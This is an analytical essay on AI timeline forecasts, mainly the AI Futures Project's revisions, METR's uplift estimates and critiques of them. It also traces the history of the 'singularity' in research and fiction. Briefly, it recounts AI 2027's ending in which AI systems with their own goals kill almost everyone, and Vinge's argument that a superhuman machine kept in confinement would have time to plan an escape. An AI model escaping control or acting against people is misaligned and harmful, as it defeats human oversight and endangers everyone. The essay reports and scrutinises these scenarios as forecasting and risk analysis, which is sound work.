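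The two surveys are not directly comparable, because the first figure is a median among some of the heaviest users of Claude's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. The AI Futures Project argues that overestimates don't distort the doubling time unless they have been getting worse. That is true if people always overstate the real gain by the same multiple, such as three. But in METR's first trial, the developers believed AI was saving them time when it was costing them time. The real gain was negative, and a negative gain can't reach 19 by doubling. It must have crossed zero at some point since then, and soon after that even a small absolute increase looks like several doublings.

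Kokotajlo guessed the inputs without working out the results in advance, and he took the similar dates from all three anchors as a reason for slightly more confidence. This agreement is weaker support than three independent measurements would be, because he chose the inputs for each method while already having a view about the date. The forecasters concede that they may have been subconsciously biased, and that Lifland looked at the simple model's results before setting his uplift values. All three methods also use the same forecast of effective compute, so an error there moves every date in the same direction.

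The forecasters then adjusted the model's output by hand. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and cut it to 60%. Kokotajlo moved his date forward by one month. His median and Lifland's were more than two years apart, although both men used the same model.

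### Growth that speeds up

Critics have objected most to the assumption that time horizons grow super-exponentially, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then take 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on, and infinitely many of them add up to 4 ÷ 0.1, or 40 months, at which point the horizon becomes infinite. This total doesn't depend on the current horizon, so a model that could manage only three-second tasks would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could manage three-hour tasks.

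The blogger titotal criticised the model behind *AI 2027* for this kind of behaviour in 2025, among other faults. Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledged a few mistakes and some poor communication, promised to fix most of them, and paid titotal $500. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were still a serious possibility, a modest claim that flaws in the model don't disprove. The model's median date for the superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland had put his own at 2030 to allow for errors he didn't know about.

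Kokotajlo gave a separate argument for super-exponential growth in a discussion of the December 2025 model on the AI Futures Project's blog. Suppose progress on a project is measured in points. A person starts from zero and adds 5 points an hour. An AI starts with 10 points because of what it already knows, but adds only 4 an hour, so the person catches up after 10 ÷ (5 − 4) = 10 hours, which is the AI's time horizon. If the AI's rate rises to 4.5, the horizon is 20 hours. At 4.75 it is 40, and at 4.875 it is 80. Each doubling requires half as much improvement as the one before. Once the rate reaches 5, the person never catches up and the horizon is infinite.

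A physicist in the same discussion replied that an infinite horizon isn't needed. A software engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career coding does ten years of coding in total, so an AI that reliably completes ten-year tasks has already passed any individual. Chess engines, he noted, play far better than grandmasters but still can't solve infinitely long puzzles. He added that the straight lines are unrealistic because performance tends to level off as time or computing power increases. Kokotajlo agreed that real curves flatten but thought the conclusion still held. He accepted constant doublings with a lower threshold as a reasonable alternative.

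That alternative would put the date in mid-2030, since ten working years is 12.7 doublings beyond Mythos Preview's horizon, if each doubling takes four months. The larger risk is that the doubling time doesn't stay at four months, or that a long horizon on METR's tasks doesn't carry over to a company's real work. There is already some evidence for the second risk. Naam found that agents' horizons on real assignments at OpenAI and Google were far shorter than benchmarks imply. He also reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

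### How *AI 2027* has compared with events

*AI 2027* makes predictions specific enough to check against events. In its scenario, AI systems improve mainly at coding through 2026, and by early that year they speed up progress in AI software to 1.5 times what people could achieve alone. Coding is close to fully automated in early 2027. China steals the leading company's model, AI takes over AI research, and within about a year this leads to superintelligence, which far surpasses the best people at every cognitive task. The scenario has two endings. In the one the team considered more likely, the companies keep racing and AI systems with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030.

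In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's quantitative predictions with what had happened so far. They gave each prediction a pace, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. Averaged over categories of prediction, progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%, but they considered this a worse indicator.

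By August they put the pace at 70% to 90%. Some of the rise may be because they had dropped the oldest predictions from the evaluation, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025.

The August dates fit an Automated Coder arriving about 20 months after the scenario's publication in April 2025. If progress runs at 75% of the scenario's pace, those 20 months become 27, which gives mid-2027. At 60%, they become 33, which gives early 2028. Both estimates assume that percentage stays the same, but most of the predictions graded so far concern ordinary growth, and the scenario's most dramatic claims are all about 2027.

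The scenario's qualitative predictions have a mixed record. The AI Futures Project considers the early-2026 chapter, about coding automation, very accurate. In the mid-2026 chapter, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, but there is no sign that this has happened. The leading company in the scenario also has better security than the real companies appear to have. The scenario's estimate that China would be six months behind was close to the actual gap of about seven.

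One critic pointed out that the 65% was due in large part to benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while the uplift from AI was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. This was a serious objection because the rest of the scenario depends on uplift. By November, the same forecasters believed that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. AI research may really have accelerated that much in nine months, but estimates of uplift are so rough that part of the change could be measurement error.

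### Nineteen months of revisions

The medians have moved in both directions since *AI 2027* appeared. The milestones changed as well, so the rows below are not strictly comparable.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Human-level AI (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
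| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The December shift to later dates came mostly from rebuilding the model. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the new version put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, largely because it predicted that AI would speed up research less before that point.

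One reader of *AI 2027* lost some trust in the forecasters when the date moved from 2027 to 2031. The change was smaller than it looked, because the medians were already later than 2027 when the scenario was published, as Kokotajlo pointed out to another reader. Lifland told AXRP that 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median when they began writing in early 2024. By the time they published, his median was later, but moving the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work.

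The April revision had better evidence behind it. METR had improved its task set, and newly tested models had followed the faster trend seen since 2024. The forecasters shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. They also gave some weight to demand for coding agents, since Anthropic's Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. But Kokotajlo also lowered the threshold from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, which at a constant pace accounts for about six months of the total shift of roughly a year and a half.

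### The update of 10 November 2026

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the latest revision, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance before 2029. The forecasters also see a 35% to 65% chance that by the end of 2027 an AI will be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which they call TED-AI (top-expert-dominating AI).

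The main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7x speed-up from AI alone. In August, Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%, and the other versions had put it even lower. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total acceleration as low as 1.3x. If AI accounted for 80% of the increase in that case, the speed-up from AI alone would be only about 1.24x.

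They then estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
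| Keep only runs of the existing model that show a 1.7x speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method runs the model many times with randomly drawn inputs and keeps only the runs that match the new estimate. A match was very unlikely under the model, so the remaining runs are unusual. In most of them, AI systems already had high research taste by September 2026, typically about that of a median researcher. If the model failed to predict the acceleration because its structure is wrong, selecting its most extreme runs doesn't fix the problem. The dates become later if the runs must also match an estimated 1.2x speed-up in May.

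There is some evidence on whether AI has that much research taste. Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, though only on tasks with checkable answers. OpenAI's research staff, surveyed in autumn 2026, still considered themselves better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). One of them doubted the advantage would last.

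The forecasters published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They call their analysis of why the earlier model failed highly preliminary, and say that staff may overstate their uplift.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. The assessment adds that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the assessment "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the people most alarmed by the findings, agreed that the debate urgently needs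 more and better evidence.

### Replies to the November forecast

Tadepalli (2026), who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, gives the most detailed reply in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. He argues that Anthropic may have sped up because it gave its researchers more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the computing power for experiments relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, so the two causes probably occurred together.

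Tadepalli also doubts the 12x uplift from Anthropic's informal polls, which staff answered with emoji reactions. His earlier analysis used a more cautious 7x. He now calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models.

His figures fit a rule in which research output is proportional to each person's speed but only to the square root of the number of people, because colleagues working in parallel duplicate effort and wait for one another. Making a staff seven times as fast therefore raises output as much as making it 49 times as large. Under that rule, Anthropic could lose 48 of every 49 researchers and, if the rest kept the AI, still produce as much research as its full staff would without it.

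When OpenAI asked its researchers about a trade of this kind, the median answer among 101 staff was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the newest coding agents for three months. Losing 40% of the people leaves √0.6, or 77%, of the output, so the agents must offset this with a speed-up of about 1.3x. In Greenblatt's model, a speed-up of that size makes overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

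The 1.3x can't simply replace the 2x in Kokotajlo's calculation. Tadepalli notes that OpenAI's question used the older model GPT-5.2 as the alternative, so the 1.3x omits whatever that model already contributed. The figure also covers research as a whole instead of coding. But OpenAI's question is better than asking people for a multiple, because they have to weigh AI against something they would miss. The resulting figure is far below 7x, and Tadepalli thinks the true uplift is only a little higher than 1.3x.

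OpenAI's models also show much less acceleration than Anthropic's. On OpenAI's own version of the ECI, they have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 1.17 times Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the leading models since late 2024. METR's central figure for Anthropic is 1.9 times. Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind has caught up on public benchmarks, although most observers thought its internal models were weaker. If better internal AI were already the main source of progress, a company with worse models should have fallen further behind. The AI Futures Project's case therefore depends heavily on one company, and on evidence that the company redacted.

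A correct forecast for AI research would still leave the date of the broader milestone uncertain. METR studied research on AI, where results are often quick to check. To match the top experts in other fields, an AI might need data from those fields that takes a long time to collect, and METR's assessment has no evidence on whether it would.

Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts the direction of the update but not its size. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He points out that small differences in acceleration can change the date dramatically. He also thinks many people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, because the companies had already been describing their pace.

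### What the revisions say about the forecasts

Revising a forecast in both directions isn't a fault in itself. Forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it immediately, so good forecasts move unpredictably. The move to later dates in December 2025 is mild evidence that the forecasters don't simply shorten their timelines whenever they publish.

The size of the revisions is more troubling. In August, Lifland forecast a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030. If the probability was spread evenly between those dates, he saw about an 18% chance by the end of 2027. A Superhuman AI Researcher must also be an Automated Coder, so its chance was lower. Three months later, he considered a Superhuman AI Researcher likely by the end of 2027. His odds for it had gone from about 1 to 4 or longer to better than even, which is justified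 only if the new evidence was at least four times as likely if the milestone arrives in 2027 as if it doesn't.

A direct measurement of research speed at several companies might be that strong. The estimate probably isn't, because it covers only one company, its range is wide, and METR didn't rule out a rival explanation. The forecasters did have other evidence, though. Tadepalli also finds it suspicious that people changed their forecast dates so much in response to METR's findings and so little in response to the evidence against those findings.

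In December, however, the forecasters moved their dates back largely because they expected less help from AI before full automation, and METR's estimate is about that same kind of help. If METR is right, the earlier, cruder model was closer on this point than the more careful one that replaced it. Better modelling doesn't necessarily make a forecast more accurate when its inputs are judgements about something nobody has measured well.

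The spread of past medians gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. Lifland's ranged from 2027 to early 2032 within one year, and much of the movement came from changes to the model and its thresholds. These methods aren't precise enough to justify giving a median to the month. They still make a date in the next several years hard to dismiss, because even the pessimistic inputs in the uplift calculation give 2030 if the growth continues.

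The forecasts will be hard to check if development slows. Since August they have been explicitly conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so after a deliberate pause, a missed date would not show whether the forecast was wrong. The uplift curve can be tested sooner. With Kokotajlo's values, uplift should reach 3x in January 2027 and 5x in June. A randomised trial could detect gains that large, if METR could find enough programmers willing to work without AI.

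## The singularity in research writing and in fiction

In *AI 2027*, AI advances from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year, a step many people would call the singularity. The word comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a graph goes to infinity and stops giving useful results. The best-known example is the centre of a black hole, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity*.

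The word "singularity" has no agreed meaning when applied to history. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings. Some writers mean that technology grows ever faster. Others mean the moment when growth peaks and starts to slow. In a few mathematical models, progress becomes infinite on a particular date, though hardly anyone believes this could literally happen.

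The most common uses of the term "singularity" belong to three schools of thought, which Yudkowsky (2007) distinguishes in a short essay. He gives each school a "core claim" and a much bolder "strong claim".

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring faster change than the past did | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can date future inventions fairly precisely | Ray Kurzweil |
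| Event horizon | Minds smarter than people will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything about the world after such minds exist | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can design minds that are smarter still | The process runs away and soon produces superintelligence | I. J. Good |

The three core claims support one another, but none guarantees the others. Faster technological change would bring smarter-than-human minds sooner, and those minds would speed up change and make it harder to foresee. In one of Sandberg's models, however, machine intelligence rises at a constant rate while human intelligence stays the same. If people score between 95 and 105, and machines start at zero and gain five points a year, machines score below every person for the first 19 years, then overtake everyone over the next two. The change would feel sudden,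 although progress never accelerated and no machine improved itself.

The strong claims contradict one another. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to predict the computers of 2099. If smarter-than-human machines arrive before then, the strong event-horizon claim implies that no such prediction is possible, and the strong intelligence-explosion claim implies that this one greatly underestimates the pace of progress. A writer who uses a smooth curve to date the singularity and then describes it as a runaway process is therefore relying on two claims that can't both be true.

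### Testing the three claims

Accelerating change is the easiest to test, because it implies a particular pattern in historical data. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the world's population to the curve

N(t) = C / (T − t)

where C is a constant and T is the date at which the population becomes infinite. Every time the remaining time halves, the population doubles. The title of their paper put T at Friday 13 November 2026. There were about 3 billion people in 1960, so the curve gives roughly 6 billion in mid-1993 and 12 billion in early 2010. The true figure for 2010 was about 7 billion. Sandberg notes that several researchers had considered the curve a good fit to the historical data, but that the population has departed from it since 1970.

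Technological change is harder to measure than population. Theodore Modis collected turning points in the history of life and civilisation, estimated how much each had increased complexity, and found that an S-shaped curve fitted best. The curve placed the present about halfway through and implied that change would slow. Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of major shifts doubles every decade. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so both readings are possible until the slowdown is visible. The choice of turning points also affects the result. Sandberg warns that recent events are better documented and seem more dramatic, which makes history appear to speed up.

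The economist Robin Hanson found a different pattern in estimates of world output over two million years. Three periods of steady growth fit the data well. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting period, every 909 years in the farming period and every 6.3 years in the industrial period. Growth became about 250 times as fast at the first transition and about 140 times as fast at the second. After another jump of that size, the world economy would double every 9 to 16 days. If each period lasts for a similar number of doublings, the next jump will come some time this century. This forecast is testable, but two past transitions are very little to base it on.

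The strong event-horizon claim gives an observer much less to check. Vinge told *Wired* in 1995, in an interview recorded by Elon University, that he chose the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Yudkowsky illustrates the claim with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, since anyone who could always predict its moves would have to play as well as it did. But a spectator who couldn't foresee any of its moves could still safely predict that it would beat an amateur. Some predictions about a superhuman mind might therefore be possible if people knew what it was trying to achieve. In Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), an email debate that Vinge joined, the programmer Hal Finney asked whether people could understand their posthuman successors, and the participants did not treat the answer as obvious.

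Unpredictability doesn't require intelligent machines either. Nobody in 1700 could have described the year 2000. The statistician Cosma Shalizi has suggested that the singularity is already in our past, and a writer in The New Atlantis replied that if people can debate whether it has happened, it can't be the one its believers hope for. The claim becomes testable only if its cause is specified. Vinge specified the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and gave a date for it.

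Sandberg thought that historical trends were probably not evidence for or against an intelligence explosion. It would begin only when machines became good enough to improve themselves, so steady growth before then wouldn't rule it out. A better test is whether AI research speeds up as AI does more of the work, which METR tried to estimate at Anthropic in October 2026.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

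The worry that machine reasoning might outpace human reasoning is older than the computer. Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, finds it in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872).

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to John von Neumann, a founder of computing who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation about ever faster technological progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. The passage is Ulam's summary of the conversation, not von Neumann's own writing, and it doesn't mention intelligent machines. Vinge (1993) quotes it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and observes that von Neumann was apparently still thinking of normal progress.

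In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". He also thought that somebody would probably build such a machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, connected von Neumann's word "singularity" with Good's machine. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity* quotes his recollection that he first used the term on a scientific panel in 1982. Vinge confirms in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* that his first printed version was a piece of about 900 words in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In that piece, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then become as impenetrable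 as the centre of a black hole.

Vernor Vinge wrote in a 1993 paper, presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA, that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He considered three possible routes besides AI. Large computer networks might "wake up", people might become superhuman by working closely with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain.

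Vinge's predicted date rested mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, so it depended on how much hardware a mind needs. He described a 1992 workshop where most participants expected computers to match the brain in 10 to 40 years. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand, while another suspected they might be ten billion times too weak. If computing power doubles every two years, a thousandfold increase takes 20 years and a ten-billionfold increase takes 66. The larger gap would therefore have put the date at about 2058, well outside Vinge's window.

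He returned to the paper in 2003, in comments printed in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), and still considered the window reasonable. But he now thought the strongest argument against a singularity was that people might never learn to write software good enough to use the hardware. He proposed, half-seriously, a law under which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Going from a thousand units of hardware to a million would then double the software's effectiveness, and doubling it again would take a trillion units. He joked that programmers would have a bleak future because they would have to cope with centuries of old code.

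Vinge therefore recommended watching progress with large software projects and the use of ideas from biology in massively parallel computing. Both have since moved in the direction his forecast depends on. Language models are neural networks, which borrow loosely from the brain, and one of them has rebuilt a toolkit of 16,000 lines. No model could rebuild the largest programs in that test, so large software projects are still an obstacle, though a smaller one.

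The period Vinge predicted runs until the end of 2030. If the AI Futures Project's November forecast of AI that matches top experts at nearly everything is correct, Vinge's event would fall within that period or close to it. Researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave 2042 for a similar milestone, which would make his prediction more than a decade too early.

Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, popularized the idea with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes him defining the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life. He dates it to 2045, according to LessWrong. A period has no sharp beginning, so people in 2046 could disagree about whether he had been right. His 2029 date for a machine that can pass as human in conversation is easier to check. The 16-year gap makes sense if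 progress follows a smooth curve, as he believes, but not if human-level machines quickly set off an intelligence explosion.

Kurzweil's model also avoids infinite growth. Knowledge speeds up its own growth, and computing resources grow exponentially by themselves, so the growth rate keeps rising but stays finite. Sandberg asks why those resources wouldn't also depend on knowledge, in which case the equations would give infinite knowledge on a finite date. Kurzweil considered that possibility and tentatively ruled out faster growth, partly because infinite information seemed so unlikely. The shape of his curve therefore depends partly on his judgement about which results are believable.

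### How the idea moved between novelists and researchers

Vinge presented the singularity partly as a problem for science fiction writing, his second profession. In 1993 he reported that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology could do, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once place what they couldn't imagine millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations put it in the near future. In *Omni* he had written that a story set more than a century ahead needed an intervening nuclear war to slow progress enough for the world to remain intelligible. Writers' difficulty in imagining the future doesn't show when the singularity would arrive, and Vinge based his date on computer hardware.

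Nine of the 30 numbered sources in Vinge's 1993 paper are works of fiction, including two of his own. His lecture notes, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), list possible routes to the singularity and cite both research and stories, with Good's paper next to *The End of Man?*, a novel by the physicist Hannes Alfvén. The *Whole Earth Review* printed a version of the 1993 paper as *Technological Singularity* (1993). Stewart Brand, the founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, introduced Vinge there through his fiction and noted that people often named his story "True Names" as an inspiration to the pioneers of life online.

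Science-fiction magazines also published speculative nonfiction. Broderick (2012), who wrote the first book on the singularity, traces the general idea of exponentially accelerating change to an article by G. Harry Stine in the science-fiction magazine *Analog*.

Good is the usual example of a researcher who influenced fiction. He reportedly advised Stanley Kubrick on computers for the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which the spaceship's computer, HAL 9000, kills most of the crew. *The rapture of the nerds* (it.gen.nz, 2009) suggests that Good may have invented HAL, but advising on a film is weak evidence of that. HAL also never designs a better computer, so the film does not depict an intelligence explosion.

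In the 1990s much of the exchange took place on one email list run by the Extropians, a group of technology enthusiasts who hoped to overcome ageing and other human limits. Hanson, Yudkowsky and Finney all wrote there. A founder of the group's institute recalls in an interview published by Roots of Progress that the novelist Charles Stross credited years of reading the list for the ideas in his novel *Accelerando*. This account is second-hand, but it is plausible because the book covers subjects that were popular on the list.

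*There and Back Again*, a journal article on science fiction and popular science, argues that *Accelerando* in turn encourages readers to believe in the singularity and in uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer. It also argues that the influence hasn't been constant, because science fiction in the 1980s rejected popular science's promises of immortality.

In a 2008 interview quoted by Canavan (2008), Stross himself complained that many writers had misunderstood Vinge and that the singularity had become "magic pixie dust that could do anything". A writer who needs an impossible device can have a superhuman mind invent it without explaining how it works.

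### Four stories

Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) avoids depicting the singularity by skipping past it. People can seal themselves in stasis fields, where no time passes, and some emerge to find that the rest of humanity has disappeared. The SF Encyclopedia describes the singularity as only implied, and the survivors argue over other explanations, such as an attack. Those who entered stasis last before the disappearance own by far the most powerful machines, so the reader can see that technology was accelerating but never sees where it led. The plot is a murder investigation among the survivors, which a reader can follow without understanding anything superhuman.

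Marc Stiegler's "The Gentle Seduction" (*Analog*, April 1989) depicts the singularity as a gradual change. It opens with a man asking a woman whether she has heard of Singularity. He credits the idea to "Vernor and Vinge", as if they were two people, and describes a time when technology changes too fast for anyone to keep up. This is accelerating change rather than Vinge's own claim. The woman wants nothing to do with it. But over a very long life she accepts one improvement after another, each sensible at the time, until she has become something her younger self would have refused to be. The story remains understandable because it follows one person and changes her in small steps.

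In Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), three generations of a family live through the singularity. Machines eventually take the solar system apart to build a Matrioshka brain, nested shells of computers that run on the Sun's energy. The characters can copy their minds and come back from the dead, but they remain recognisably human and watch most of the transformation from outside.

The novel's characters also argue about whether the singularity has happened, in a scene quoted by the blogger lethargic_man. Ang dates it to the liberation of some uploaded lobsters. Boris replies that a singularity means an infinite rate of change, so it can't have happened yet. Pierre chooses 1969, when the first data crossed the network that became the internet, because nobody before then could have predicted the world that followed. Boris then dismisses the idea as recycled religion. None of them has the facts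 wrong, but they disagree because they define the singularity differently, as people outside the novel do.

In Ken MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* (1998), the enemies are posthumans who live on Jupiter and descend from people who uploaded themselves. The narrator belongs to a force that guards the rest of the solar system against them. Shalizi's review, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, describes the society this force protects as a socialist utopia of thirty billion people. In *MacLeod's Cassini Division*, Hanson (2000) told the Extropians that "people like us are clearly the bad guys", though he found it interesting to learn what their worst crimes were supposed to be.

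One of MacLeod's characters calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds", after the belief of some Christians that God will suddenly take the faithful up to heaven. The better-known version, "the rapture of the nerds", seems to have come from this line. Stross credited MacLeod with it in 2008, and Cory Doctorow, who used it with Stross as a book title, says in a note to *Argosy Magazine (with Charlie Stross)* (2004) that they took it from MacLeod. No earlier printed use has turned up, but MacLeod may not have been the first to make the joke. Red Herring (1999) reported, a year after the novel, that Extropians spoke of "the technorapture". By 2007 Yudkowsky was complaining that people who had picked up none of the three claims dismissed the subject as "geek religion".

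### What a plot needs

These stories share features that make them work as fiction but that a forecast doesn't need. The first is a sudden break. In his 2003 comments, Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff, in which superhuman minds take control within a few hundred hours, from a soft one that lasts decades or more than a century. He illustrated the hard takeoff with Greg Bear's story "Blood Music", in which engineered cells transform humanity, and the soft one with a non-fiction book by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

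If the singularity takes a hundred years, the people who see it begin are normally dead before it ends, so a novelist has to extend their lives, as Stiegler does, or follow a family, as Stross does. A forecaster can describe a slow change without doing either. Hanson's economic model of machine intelligence, for example, produces a transition of a few years without any self-improving machine, because machines become cheaper than human workers and companies can build more of them on demand.

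A story also needs someone for the reader to care about, and if superhuman minds are incomprehensible by definition, that person can't be one of them. The SF Encyclopedia lists several ways around this. A writer can show people the change leaves behind, like those in "Blood Music" who are immune to it. The singularity can happen long before the story begins, as in Stross's *Singularity Sky*, or the book can end just before the singularity starts. In Frank Herbert's *Dune*, people banned thinking machines after a holy war named after Butler. Vinge called such devices the science-fiction writer's "bag of tricks" for keeping superhuman machines out of the plot.

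These novels all leave human beings alive, whereas Vinge's paper lists extinction among the possible outcomes. Readers who knew the singularity only from novels would probably overestimate how often people survive it, because a world without people is hard to write about. The scenario *AI 2027* has no hero to keep alive, so almost everyone can die in one of its endings.

A villain in fiction needs goals. HAL and the posthumans on Jupiter have plans of their own, which gives the human characters something to fight. Good's argument requires only that a machine be very skilled at designing machines, and it would work equally well if the machine had no ambitions.

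Vinge's paper uses the same technique to argue that people couldn't safely keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asks readers to imagine that they are prisoners in their own homes, with captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. The prisoners could plan an escape for five years while about two and a half minutes passed for their captors. The comparison makes a good case that such a machine would have time to find a way out, but readers only assume that it would want to, because they have imagined themselves as the prisoner.

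## Whether automated programming would lead to an intelligence explosion

Good gives a short argument for an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement in AI makes the next one faster.

### The argument in Good and in Chalmers

Good made the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). As numbered steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
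2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. An intelligence explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 holds if people built the first such machine and a better one is possible. The first machine was the best they could do, so a better designer could improve on it. Step 4 is much weaker, because the next machine might be only slightly better and might take longer to design than the last. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that it may not, if ideas become harder to find or another part of the process can't keep up.

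The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more careful version of the argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He uses "AI" for a machine as intelligent as a person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
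3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers uses "defeater" for anything that keeps intelligent beings from using their abilities to build more intelligent machines, such as a war or a decision not to build the next machine. He allows centuries for "before long" and decades for "soon after", so he could be right even if nothing like the one-year intelligence explosion in *AI 2027* happens.

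Premise 2 assumes that people will reach AI by a method they can extend, for example by training a larger network. For premise 3, Chalmers relies on his proportionality thesis, that any gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. If each machine can build one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, then after 25 generations the latest machine is about 11 times as intelligent as the first. If each gain is only half the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the machines keep improving forever but never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the first. The conclusion therefore depends on how quickly the gains shrink, which has to be measured.

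### From programming to making AI

Both arguments start from a machine that is good at every intellectual task, but an AI that outperforms all programmers might do only part of the work of making its successor. That work includes thinking of a change, writing the code for it, testing it in experiments that occupy expensive processors, interpreting the results, and training a full model on suitable data. Automated programming directly speeds up only the writing of code.

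Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and AI researchers, describe AI development as a loop. Better training methods, together with computing power, produce more capable models, and those models help researchers find better methods. The group measures the methods by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can reach the same capability with half the computing power. Measured by the computing power needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, doubling about every nine months.

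The loop of AI building better AI can slow down at several points. If AI lacks the taste to choose experiments, people still have to choose them, and their number is limited. If an experiment needs a thousand processors for a week, faster coding doesn't shorten the run. The AI systems doing the research also need computing power, and the models they design need data to learn from.

METR (2026) tried to calculate how much faster coding is worth to a researcher. It started from Anthropic's figure that each engineer was contributing eight times as much code by the second quarter of 2026. People who can code faster also divide their time differently, so eight times as much code doesn't mean that an hour of coding achieves eight times as much. METR's formula for the gain is

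U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

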